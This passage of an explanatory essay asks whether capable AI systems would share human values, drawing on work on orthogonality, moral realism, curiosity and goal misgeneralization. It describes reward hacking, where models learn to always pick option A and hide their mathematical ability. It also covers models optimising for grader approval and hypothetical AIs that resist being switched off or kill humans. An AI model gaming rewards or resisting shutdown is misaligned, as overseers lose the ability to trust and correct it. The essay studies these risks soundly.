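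An agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants, so one could sensibly object that almost any agent would need something like boredom. Yudkowsky accepts that exploring is useful but thinks that most possible agents would explore only when the expected gain exceeded the loss. Suppose that trying something new loses an agent 10 units of what it values and has a 1% chance of revealing an activity that yields 2 more units a day than its current favourite. With 1,000 days left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the agent should explore. With 400 days left, the expected gain is only 8 units, so the agent does better to repeat its favourite until the end, whereas a person would probably get bored anyway. An agent with a longer future would explore for longer, although improvements would become harder to find as its favourite got better.

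Humans admire many kinds of accomplishment, partly because no single one satisfies them for long. A mind with linear values might devote all its resources to one kind and none to the others, even if it valued that kind only 1% more. A mind with satiable values might want a theorem proved once and have no interest in a shorter proof. Humans are not satiable about everything, since a runner who breaks a world record usually wants to break it again.

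### Whether other people's results count

The appeal of a record lies partly in the people who do not hold it. Let *r* be a machine's own result, *h* the best human result, and *b* the value that the machine places on each point of its lead:

utility = *r* + *b* × (*r* − *h*)

Suppose a machine's utility is its own result plus *b* times the difference between that result and the best human's. If *b* is 0, the human result makes no difference, so a machine that scores 70 has a utility of 70 whether the best human scored 60 or 80. If *b* is 0.5, its utility is 75 when the best human scored 60 and 65 when the best human scored 80. Outdoing humans is an end in itself only if *b* is above 0. A machine with *b* at 0 might still try to beat people as a means to another goal, such as winning a contract.

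When *b* is 0.5, the formula also gives the machine a reason to make humans do worse, because it gains 5 units of utility if the human score falls by 10. This is probably a reason to be cautious about wanting a machine to share human competitiveness. When *b* is −1, the machine's own result cancels out and its utility is *h*, the human score.

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. One way to do this is to compare themselves with others, since it is hard to know how good a singer you are without hearing other singers. A machine with a direct measure of its own performance would not need comparison for that purpose. For abilities, Festinger added "a unidirectional drive upward", which Noba's *Social Comparison*, a teaching text, explains as a desire to perform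 better and better. People use the performance of others as the benchmark.

Evidence that people want to be ahead for its own sake has to come from cases where pursuing the lead leaves them worse off. *Pyrrhic victories* reports auction experiments, including "Stanford vs. Berkeley", and concludes that a desire for status makes people compete in ways that can lose them money. That experiment recruited only 47 participants, all men, so it is modest evidence about humans in general, though its conclusion won't surprise most people who have watched two bidders at an auction.

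*What Values May an AI Learn?* favours a theory on which the human brain rewards or punishes people for merely imagining how others would feel about them. Someone tempted to lie feels bad at the thought of friends finding out, even when they almost certainly never will. The same mechanism would make imagined applause pleasant to someone practising alone for years. According to the essay, nobody currently knows how to give an AI a similar reward.

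Even a machine with a positional preference might have no interest in beating humans. Noba points out that a professional athlete is far more likely to compare herself with other professionals than with amateurs. A very capable machine that wanted to win might likewise compare itself with other machines, or with last year's version of itself, and leave the human record out of *h*.

### Whether difficulty counts

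In 1873 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 707 decimal places of pi that he had worked out by hand over many years. He made a mistake, and everything after the 527th place was wrong. An ordinary laptop can now compute all 707 correctly in far less than a second, yet Shanks's 527 places still seem more impressive.

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, and it must lead to the product through the person's competence rather than by luck. Difficulty depends on how much effort the process takes. She thinks overcoming it is valuable because it exercises the will and the ability to reason, and that it can be valuable even when the product is worth very little.

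If effort is what makes something difficult, the same result can be an achievement for Shanks but not for a laptop. This makes "superhuman achievement" an awkward idea, because the better a machine becomes at a task, the less effort it needs and the less of an achievement its success is. The enormous amount of computation used in training probably wasn't effort by the machine in Bradford's sense. It seems more like part of an achievement by the engineers.

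When a task is hard only for humans, its product may still be valuable to anyone who can use it, and a person who completes it has still achieved something, because the work was hard for them. But the machine has no reason to regard the task as a feat. Holding one's breath for five minutes is remarkable for a person but routine for a seal. The machine might have achievements of its own, at problems that are hard for it, though these could be problems that no human would recognise or want solved.

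Some people choose difficulty when they could avoid it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but does not carry it there by hand. She accepts rules that forbid the efficient methods because without them there would be no golf. The simple model of a score treats effort purely as a cost, so it does not explain her choice. A mind that wanted balls in holes and saw effort only as a cost would carry them there. It could still play excellent golf if that served some other purpose, but it would treat the rules only as restrictions it had to work under.

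Suits imagined a utopia where machines do all the necessary work and argued that people there would be left with games. So far, chess supports his view. People kept playing after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, just as they kept running after cars became faster than runners. But people don't value difficulty in every task. A patient who wants a cure for her disease won't value it less because a machine found it easily. So a mind indifferent to difficulty could agree with humans about the worth of a cure but not understand why they value marathons.

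### Whether there is one stable set of values

Each mind imagined so far has had definite, unchanging values. Humans fit this description only roughly, since people change their minds, regret things and want incompatible things at once. An artificial mind could be far more consistent than a person, as Bostrom's pi machine is, or so much less consistent that there is no single answer to what it wants.

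Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

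On programming tasks, they checked which automatic tests a model's code passed over 30 attempts. Their formula gives these values for a single test:

| Attempts that pass, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that rarely fails automatically has a high error-incoherence. Over many tests, the two can differ. For example, a model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has a pass rate of 90% and an error-incoherence of 0.

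The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable.

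The results for model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

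Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 machines, organisms, humans and institutions, five ranked the list by intelligence, and the other six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are only the opinions of a few people, but they have some plausibility. A reader commenting on one critique of the research gave the example of Google, which is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees.

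The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny errors could have an error-incoherence close to 1 and still pursue a goal very effectively, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded much of this, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models.

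Research on preferences, however, suggests that language models become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The models only stated these preferences and did not have to act on them, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that coherence also rises with capability when models have to carry out the tasks they choose.

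The findings on error-incoherence and on preferences are compatible because they measure different things. An archer with shaky hands may aim at the same target all day and still scatter her arrows. Error-incoherence corresponds to the scatter, while the preference studies come closer to measuring her aim. These studies suggest that capable language models have fairly orderly preferences when asked, but such preferences don't amount to a stable goal that guides a model through a long task.

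If an artificial mind lacked stable values, it might care about a theorem in one conversation and be indifferent to it in the next. People trying to work out whether it valued mathematics would then be looking for an underlying preference that didn't exist.

### Goals in concepts that humans lack

A mind might also have a goal that people could not describe because they lack the concepts for it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of someone from 500 years ago listening to a physics student talk about voltage and current. The visitor could watch the student turn a dial until a needle reached a mark, but could not say what the student was trying to do.

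A machine that collects musical recordings could keep every Beethoven symphony and delete most other recordings without liking Beethoven. It might be selecting for a property of sound that no human has a word for, which the symphonies happen to share with the hum of a particular refrigerator. We would probably conclude that it liked Beethoven until it began keeping recordings of the refrigerator too.

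The main reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a wide variety of minds, including humans and the AI systems people are likely to build, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the world falls into those groupings. The essay gives the example of trees, which resemble each other and differ from their surroundings in so many ways that an alien studying the Earth would probably form a concept much like ours. If this holds widely enough, people should be able to describe a machine's goals in familiar terms, even when they find the goals bizarre.

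The hypothesis is more convincing for trees than for love or laughter. The essay suggests that love and laughter depend partly on circuits in the human brain, and that a mind without those circuits would find the concepts harder to learn. It also warns that training could leave a system valuing a messy collection of patterns that happened to predict reward but match no single concept. Researchers have found some features inside neural networks that they recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and many that they cannot interpret. The unexplained features may be alien concepts, or researchers may not yet have found the right way to interpret them.

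Language models are especially likely to learn human concepts because they are trained to predict human writing. A model that didn't understand kindness would make worse predictions about the text of many novels. But it could understand kindness without caring about it, much as a human can recognise the heaps that the fictional Pebblesorters consider correct, those with a prime number of pebbles, without wanting to build one.

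## Whether intelligence would lead a mind to value what humans value

A language model could understand kindness without caring about it, but perhaps a far more intelligent mind could not. Many people feel that anything clever enough to prove every theorem would also see why theorems matter. If they are right, a mind with alien values would lose them as it became more intelligent.

Even if intelligence led all minds to similar values, it would matter what those values were. If they were roughly human values, people could treat the performance humans value as something any capable mind would aim for. If they were different, there would still be a common standard, but it would not be ours, and humans might do badly by it.

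### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures the orthogonality thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. An agent could exist at almost any point on it, so a highly intelligent machine could care only about pi. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and that takes some processing power. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

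David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If so, a mind could learn everything about music without wanting to hear it. This supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi might come to understand suffering and be somewhat motivated to relieve it, but still calculate pi every time because its older desire was stronger. Or it might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would motivate it in this way. It might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, but still reliably acts to produce more digits.

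Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, a word some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. His example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". This man cares about his future pains and pleasures like anybody else, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because his thesis is about skills such as planning, and the man could still be excellent at finding the cheapest surgeon to operate without anaesthetic on a Tuesday.

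### Possible minds and likely minds

These arguments concern which minds could exist. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal its makers choose. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, argues that Bostrom's answers to critics rely on the possibility of final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else, but that this possibility does not show that a machine will have such goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then argue as if they had established a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants.

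Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, an agent's intelligence may still be evidence about its goals. Almost any height can go with almost any shoe size, yet a shop assistant who hears that a customer is two metres tall can make a decent guess at the customer's shoe size. Similarly, if 95 of every 100 highly capable machines turned out to care about mathematics, the thesis could still be true, and it would be sensible to bet that the next machine cared too. The word "orthogonal" may obscure this, because axes at right angles suggest that an agent's position on one tells us nothing about its position on the other.

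Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating digits of pi than one with human values. This is an engineering claim, separate from his orthogonality thesis. Whether it holds depends on what training instils, which reasoning about possible minds can't settle. The thesis implies only that we can't infer from a machine's brilliance that it must value what we admire.

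### Whether a better reasoner would discover what is worth doing

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone thinks about them. If it is true, a better reasoner might discover what is worth doing, just as a better chemist might discover what is in a rock.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) points out that this hope also requires objective moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Somebody who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give all three together about a 34% chance. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate anyone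 who fully grasps them, grasping them might require some faculty that a superb planner could lack.

Häggström also explains why a mind might keep a goal that looks absurd to us. Suppose someone asks a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine's only standard for comparing the two is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this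 kind, an assumption the Tall Order would put in doubt.

In exceptional cases, a machine would have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip machine's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger AI guarantees it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find if it refuses, so the machine obeys. Bostrom mentions a milder case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will trade with it. Humans might likewise be able to bargain a machine into sharing some of their values, if they had something to offer and could check its code. But the machine would have changed its values to get more paperclips, not because it had discovered that anything else was worth more.

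*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay published by Oxford University Press, describes one way the Tall Order might hold after all. Knowledge will help an agent get whatever it wants, so superintelligences would try to understand the universe much better than we do. They might find a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform what they want. The essay argues that it is human-centred to assume this would be good for us, because the purpose might have nothing to do with humans. Machines built to be friendly might then realise that we don't matter and reluctantly put us aside. Efforts to make machines rational enough to understand our interests could therefore leave us worse off than if we had not tried.

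In a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Häggström retells, the objectively correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that followed it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so we would all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. On this view of morality, a theorem or a marathon is worth only the enjoyment it causes, and a machine that produced enjoyment more efficiently would be right to ignore both.

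Moral realism would therefore replace the human standard with an objective one. The two would match only if people already have roughly the right idea of what is worth doing. Objective values might likewise have nothing to do with the pebbles that the Pebblesorters care about.

There may also be more than one set of goals that a reflective mind could settle on. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Häggström that we think of a mind's changing goals as a path through all the possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere, while the Tall Order allows only one end point. But there could be a handful of end points, and a mind's starting goals would then determine which one it reached. Human values might be close to one of these, in which case some capable minds would come to share them and others never would.

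### Reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the orthogonality thesis is true only of a narrow kind of intelligence. They discuss a standard argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that such an AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means different things in them. The first premise requires general intelligence like a human's, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

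An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A chess program that only searches for good moves takes no account of this. Nobody is afraid of such a program, because it takes no account of its electricity supply either, and a machine has to reason about the world outside the game to become dangerous.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can think about everything else that bears on its situation, they see no reason why it couldn't think about its goals.

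Häggström answers that a mind can consider an idea without accepting it. A superintelligent Go machine could consider whether killing all humans would be bad, since we can. But it might not conclude that it would be, because greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe false things. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", which is the only sense the machine has any use for, then killing everyone would not be bad if the number of wins stayed the same. If we gave the word another meaning, such as "against the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone was bad without changing its behaviour.

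Müller and Cannon seem right that a mind broad enough to plan around its own off switch could also wonder about its goals, but wondering about them doesn't give it a standard for judging them. Häggström's answer is convincing for a mind with a single clear goal, unless objective values exist and can motivate that mind, so the question again depends partly on moral realism.

Häggström's answer is weaker for a mind whose goals are vague or in conflict. He suggests that people revise their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they want, and he assumes that a superintelligence would not be. But an artificial mind could well start out with a jumble of half-formed goals, and reflection would then matter more. It might still lead to goals that seem strange to humans. For example, a machine torn between Beethoven and the hum of a refrigerator could choose the hum after careful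 thought.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right, they have shown only that a superintelligence would examine its goals, not that it would end up with human ones. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they don't advocate this position.

### Curiosity and beauty

Perhaps some human values come with intelligence because no mind could learn without them. Curiosity is the most plausible candidate, since an agent that never investigated anything would know very little.

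Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers a theory that covers both curiosity and the sense of beauty. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks. He proposes that data seem more beautiful to an observer the more briefly the observer can describe them, and that they are interesting while the description is getting shorter. Suppose a listener hears three recordings, each 1,000 bits long, and tries to store them in as few bits as possible:

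| Recording | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after study | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune the listener knows well | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A new piece with a hidden pattern | 900 | 400 | 500 |

According to Schmidhuber, a familiar tune is beautiful but no longer interesting, and noise is neither. A new piece is interesting, but only until the listener has found its whole pattern. He thinks the same drive to find new patterns motivates infants, pure mathematicians, composers and some artificial systems. If it motivated every intelligent mind, even mathematics with no practical use might appeal to all of them.

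According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Schmidhuber argued that an AI whose overriding goal was to find simple explanations would be fascinated by humans and protect them, because humans produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could get simple explanations much more easily by building devices that each turn a short "seed" into a long, complicated output, and then revealing the seeds.

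With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million bits, the machine would need about a million bits to describe the output before it learned the seed. Afterwards it would need only 256, plus a short program that it could reuse for every device. No symphony could be compressed that much. The machine would have to avoid learning the seeds in advance, which is easy to arrange. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people would find this a hollow way to satisfy curiosity, but a machine that wanted only simple explanations would have no reason to mind.

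Schmidhuber's expectations sound more modest in interviews. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs would be fascinated by life at first and lose interest once they understood it. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in each other, much as frogs are interested mostly in other frogs. This fits his theory, which makes interest depend on what the observer still has to learn. A theorem that took humans a century to prove might teach a faster learner nothing new. Even if every mind were curious, an AI's interests would resemble ours only as long as its knowledge did.

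It is also doubtful that every capable mind would value discovery for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any such mind has to investigate things, but think it could do so by estimating how useful new information would be. A mind without boredom could use the same kind of calculation to decide when to try something new.

Curiosity can lead people to discoveries whose usefulness nobody could have estimated beforehand. For example, someone might dig up an odd-looking patch of soil and find treasure. But a machine without human curiosity could notice from past cases that quick checks on odd things are sometimes useful, and set aside time for them. People also don't always find the best explanations the most interesting. They enjoyed the story that Thor throws the lightning for centuries, and many students are bored by the mathematics that explains it,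 so a machine might even explore better than people do.

A mind without curiosity could still know that curiosity is pleasant, and might be tempted to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you need to, so the drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and it might keep you opening doors instead of shopping.

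Yudkowsky and Soares mention the sense of beauty as another supposed product of intelligence, since mathematicians use it to find new results, and they expect the same reasoning to apply to most human emotions. A machine could estimate how many later proofs a theorem would shorten, and it wouldn't have to admire the theorem to do so. Such estimates take computing time, however, and a mind with limited time might rely on rules of thumb that closely resembled curiosity or taste. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, though probably not in the human form. So we should expect capable machines to explore, but their exploring would be weak evidence that they love knowledge.

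### Whether we could make sense of an alien want

A different kind of objection is that the idea of a mind with thoroughly alien values makes no sense, because we could never have grounds for saying that something had those values, or perhaps that it was a mind.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker whose language and beliefs were unknown. The problem arises even for simple actions. A woman who takes an umbrella out in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Her behaviour fits both accounts, and we choose the first because we assume that she mostly believes true things and wants sensible ones. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity and held that interpretation is impossible without it. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One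 Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the principle allows for some mistakes but requires a speaker's beliefs to be mostly true and coherent.

In essays such as *The Objectivity of Values* (1995), Davidson extended this argument from beliefs to values. *Language and the Objectivity of Value* develops it into a "shared-value thesis" that all thinking creatures share certain basic values, including some ethical ones. Of all the objections, this one would give the most support to measuring an alien mind by what humans value. Moral realism leaves open what a superintelligence would find valuable, whereas on Davidson's view nothing counts as a thinking creature unless we can find much of our own outlook in it.

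Whether the thesis is true depends on how much has to be shared. Bostrom's pi machine would agree with us about arithmetic and electricity. It would prefer a working processor to a broken one and take precautions against power cuts. We could make sense of nearly everything it did once we knew its one odd goal. If a preference for working processors counts as a shared basic value, the thesis may well be true, but we can't infer from it whether the machine cares about theorems or records. If the shared values have to include human final goals, the thesis needs further argument, because a single strange goal doesn't seem to make the rest of the machine's behaviour unintelligible.

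G. E. M. Anscombe, a British philosopher, put a stricter condition on individual wants. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined a man who says that he just wants a saucer of mud and doesn't want it for anything. We don't know what to make of him. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her explanation that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the mud has the good quality he sees in it, but that quality must really be a form of good. If he said that holding mud was restful, we would begin to understand him, because we recognise rest as a good. A machine that just wanted the sand on Boracay counted would be equally baffling.

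Many philosophers reject this condition, as Frey (2023) notes. They think people often act intentionally without seeing anything good in what they do. Someone who smashes a plate in a temper might be an example.

The American philosopher Sharon Street discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). These are imaginary people with bizarre values who have made no mistake about facts or logic. One is a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants other people to suffer. Street holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what they value and what follows from it, so this Caligula may have no reason to stop hurting people. According to a commenter on the blog exapologist (2013), she deals with the feeling that this must be wrong by separating moral reasons from the reasons a person has overall. We can then call Caligula evil without supposing that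 a good enough argument would change his mind.

Parfit's man is a less straightforward example than he seems. On Monday he willingly books an agonising operation for Tuesday, but once Tuesday arrives he cares about pain in the normal way and bitterly regrets his choice. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) credits Street with observing that his earlier and later selves are in effect at war. The pi machine has no such conflict, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

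Anscombe's example may be persuasive partly because it is one sentence about mud and tells us nothing else about the man. If a whole people traded food for mud, graded it by colour and taught their children to tell good mud from bad, most of us would say that they wanted mud, even if we never learned why. Readers of the parable likewise easily understand that the Pebblesorters want correct heaps. Davidson could fairly reply that we understand the Pebblesorters because they have philosophers and wars and are so like us in everything except pebbles. An artificial mind might have far less in common with us, which would make it harder to understand.

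If Davidson and Anscombe are right, a machine that fails their tests has no wants in the full sense. Human values would then be at least a partial guide to the goals of anything we agree to call a mind, but only because we would not call anything too different a mind. A machine that failed the tests could still calculate pi, beat people at Go and get round attempts to switch it off. Bostrom allowed for this case when he described a system with nothing that corresponds to beliefs or desires. The makers of such a machine would still need to predict its behaviour, whether or not they called it a mind.

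## What training on human tasks does to a system's goals

An artificial mind's goals depend on how people make it. Developers first train today's language models on human writing, then reward them for doing well at tasks that people chose. This could make the models' goals fairly human, since nearly everything they learn from comes from people. It could also give them goals that nobody intended, because a reward depends on what a model does, and a model can do the same thing for different reasons.

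### From predicting text to earning reward

Developers begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into predictions about what comes next. In pretraining, they run the network on books, websites, conversations and computer code, adjusting the numbers slightly each time so that it gives the actual next piece of text a higher probability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this teaches the network more than language. To continue "What is 347 × 28?" correctly, for example, it needs some way to multiply.

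In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant by giving it conversations in which a user asks for something and strengthening the kinds of reply they prefer. Much of this stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, gives each attempt a reward. In one common method, the model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the network's numbers to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. It repeats this for a huge number of problems.

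Training strengthens whatever helped the network produce the right answers, and it may also strengthen habits that happened to accompany them, but nobody writes a goal into the network at any stage.

### Several ways to earn the same reward

A system that has earned a lot of reward might want the reward, success at the task or something that accompanied both. A language model might also do well by playing a character who would. Suppose that developers train a model to write programs, that automatic tests decide the reward, and that tidy code usually went with success:

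| What the model cares about | Good tests | A test that wrongly rejects correct code | No tests and no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | Working program | Correct program, which fails | Working program |
| The grader's approval | Working program | Wrong program, which passes | No reason to do the job well |
| Tidy code | Tidy, working program | Tidy program, which may fail | Tidy program, which may not work |
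| Playing a conscientious programmer | Working program | Probably a correct program and a complaint about the test | Probably a working program |

If the tests are good, all four models get the same high score. A real model could also have a mixture of these goals, or pursue one when it writes code and another when it chats.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed in simple video games that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the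 coin and ran to the end.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Under one formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour must be more probable if we suppose it is pursuing some goal than if we suppose it is a mechanism without one. An agent that forgot how to jump and fell into a pit would meet only the first condition.

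It was unclear whether the CoinRun agents had learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of each level, though further tests favoured moving right. The part of the network that estimated future reward had also learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chose the moves. Even for a small network playing a simple game, then, there was no single clear answer to what its goal was.

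Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training reward was consistent with a preference for either yellow things or lines, so the reward alone could not determine which it would pursue. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys that were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, treating an instrumental goal as though it were a final one even though half the keys were useless.

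More varied training made CoinRun agents go for the coin far more often, even when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of their training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a wrong goal can survive training if the situations that expose it are rare. Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level except 1 in 1,000. An agent that always runs right misses the coin in that level and earns 9.99 on average, while one that wants the coin earns 10. Standard training maximises the average, so it barely favours the coin collector. The paper proposes minimising the worst regret instead, where regret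 is the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could have earned. The runner's worst regret is 10 and the collector's is 0, so this training strongly favours the collector. In theory this removes the problem, but existing methods only reduce it. It also works only if the trainer's levels include one where the coin is out of place.

### Always option A

The CoinRun agents were trained from scratch, without any human writing. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them. For some models the right answer was always option A, while for others its position varied. Models were rewarded exactly when they answered correctly, but those in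 the first group could do so either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answer in random positions. A small Qwen2.5 model trained with varied answer positions got about 67% right. The same model trained with the answer always at A chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained this way mostly still solved the problems. Size does not fully explain the difference, because a Llama model bigger than several of the affected ones fell from 82% to 31%.

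Some of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics, since their written reasoning reached the right number before they picked A. For one Qwen2.5 model, this happened on about 19% of the problems according to a check that compared numbers, and on about 66% according to another language model that judged the reasoning. The exact rate is doubtful because the two measures differ so much, but both rose sharply with the biased training, so a low score in this experiment often hid mathematical ability.

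The habit spread to other subjects. The small Qwen2.5 model chose A on 72–80% of 50 general-knowledge questions, against 24–32% after unbiased training. Offered a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it picked the harmful one 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first arrangement could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the model liked doing harm. This was a single question, though, and choosing A may be more of a habit than a goal. After 200 more training steps with the answers in varied positions, some models recovered, but the small Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions in two of its three training runs.

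### Caring about the grader

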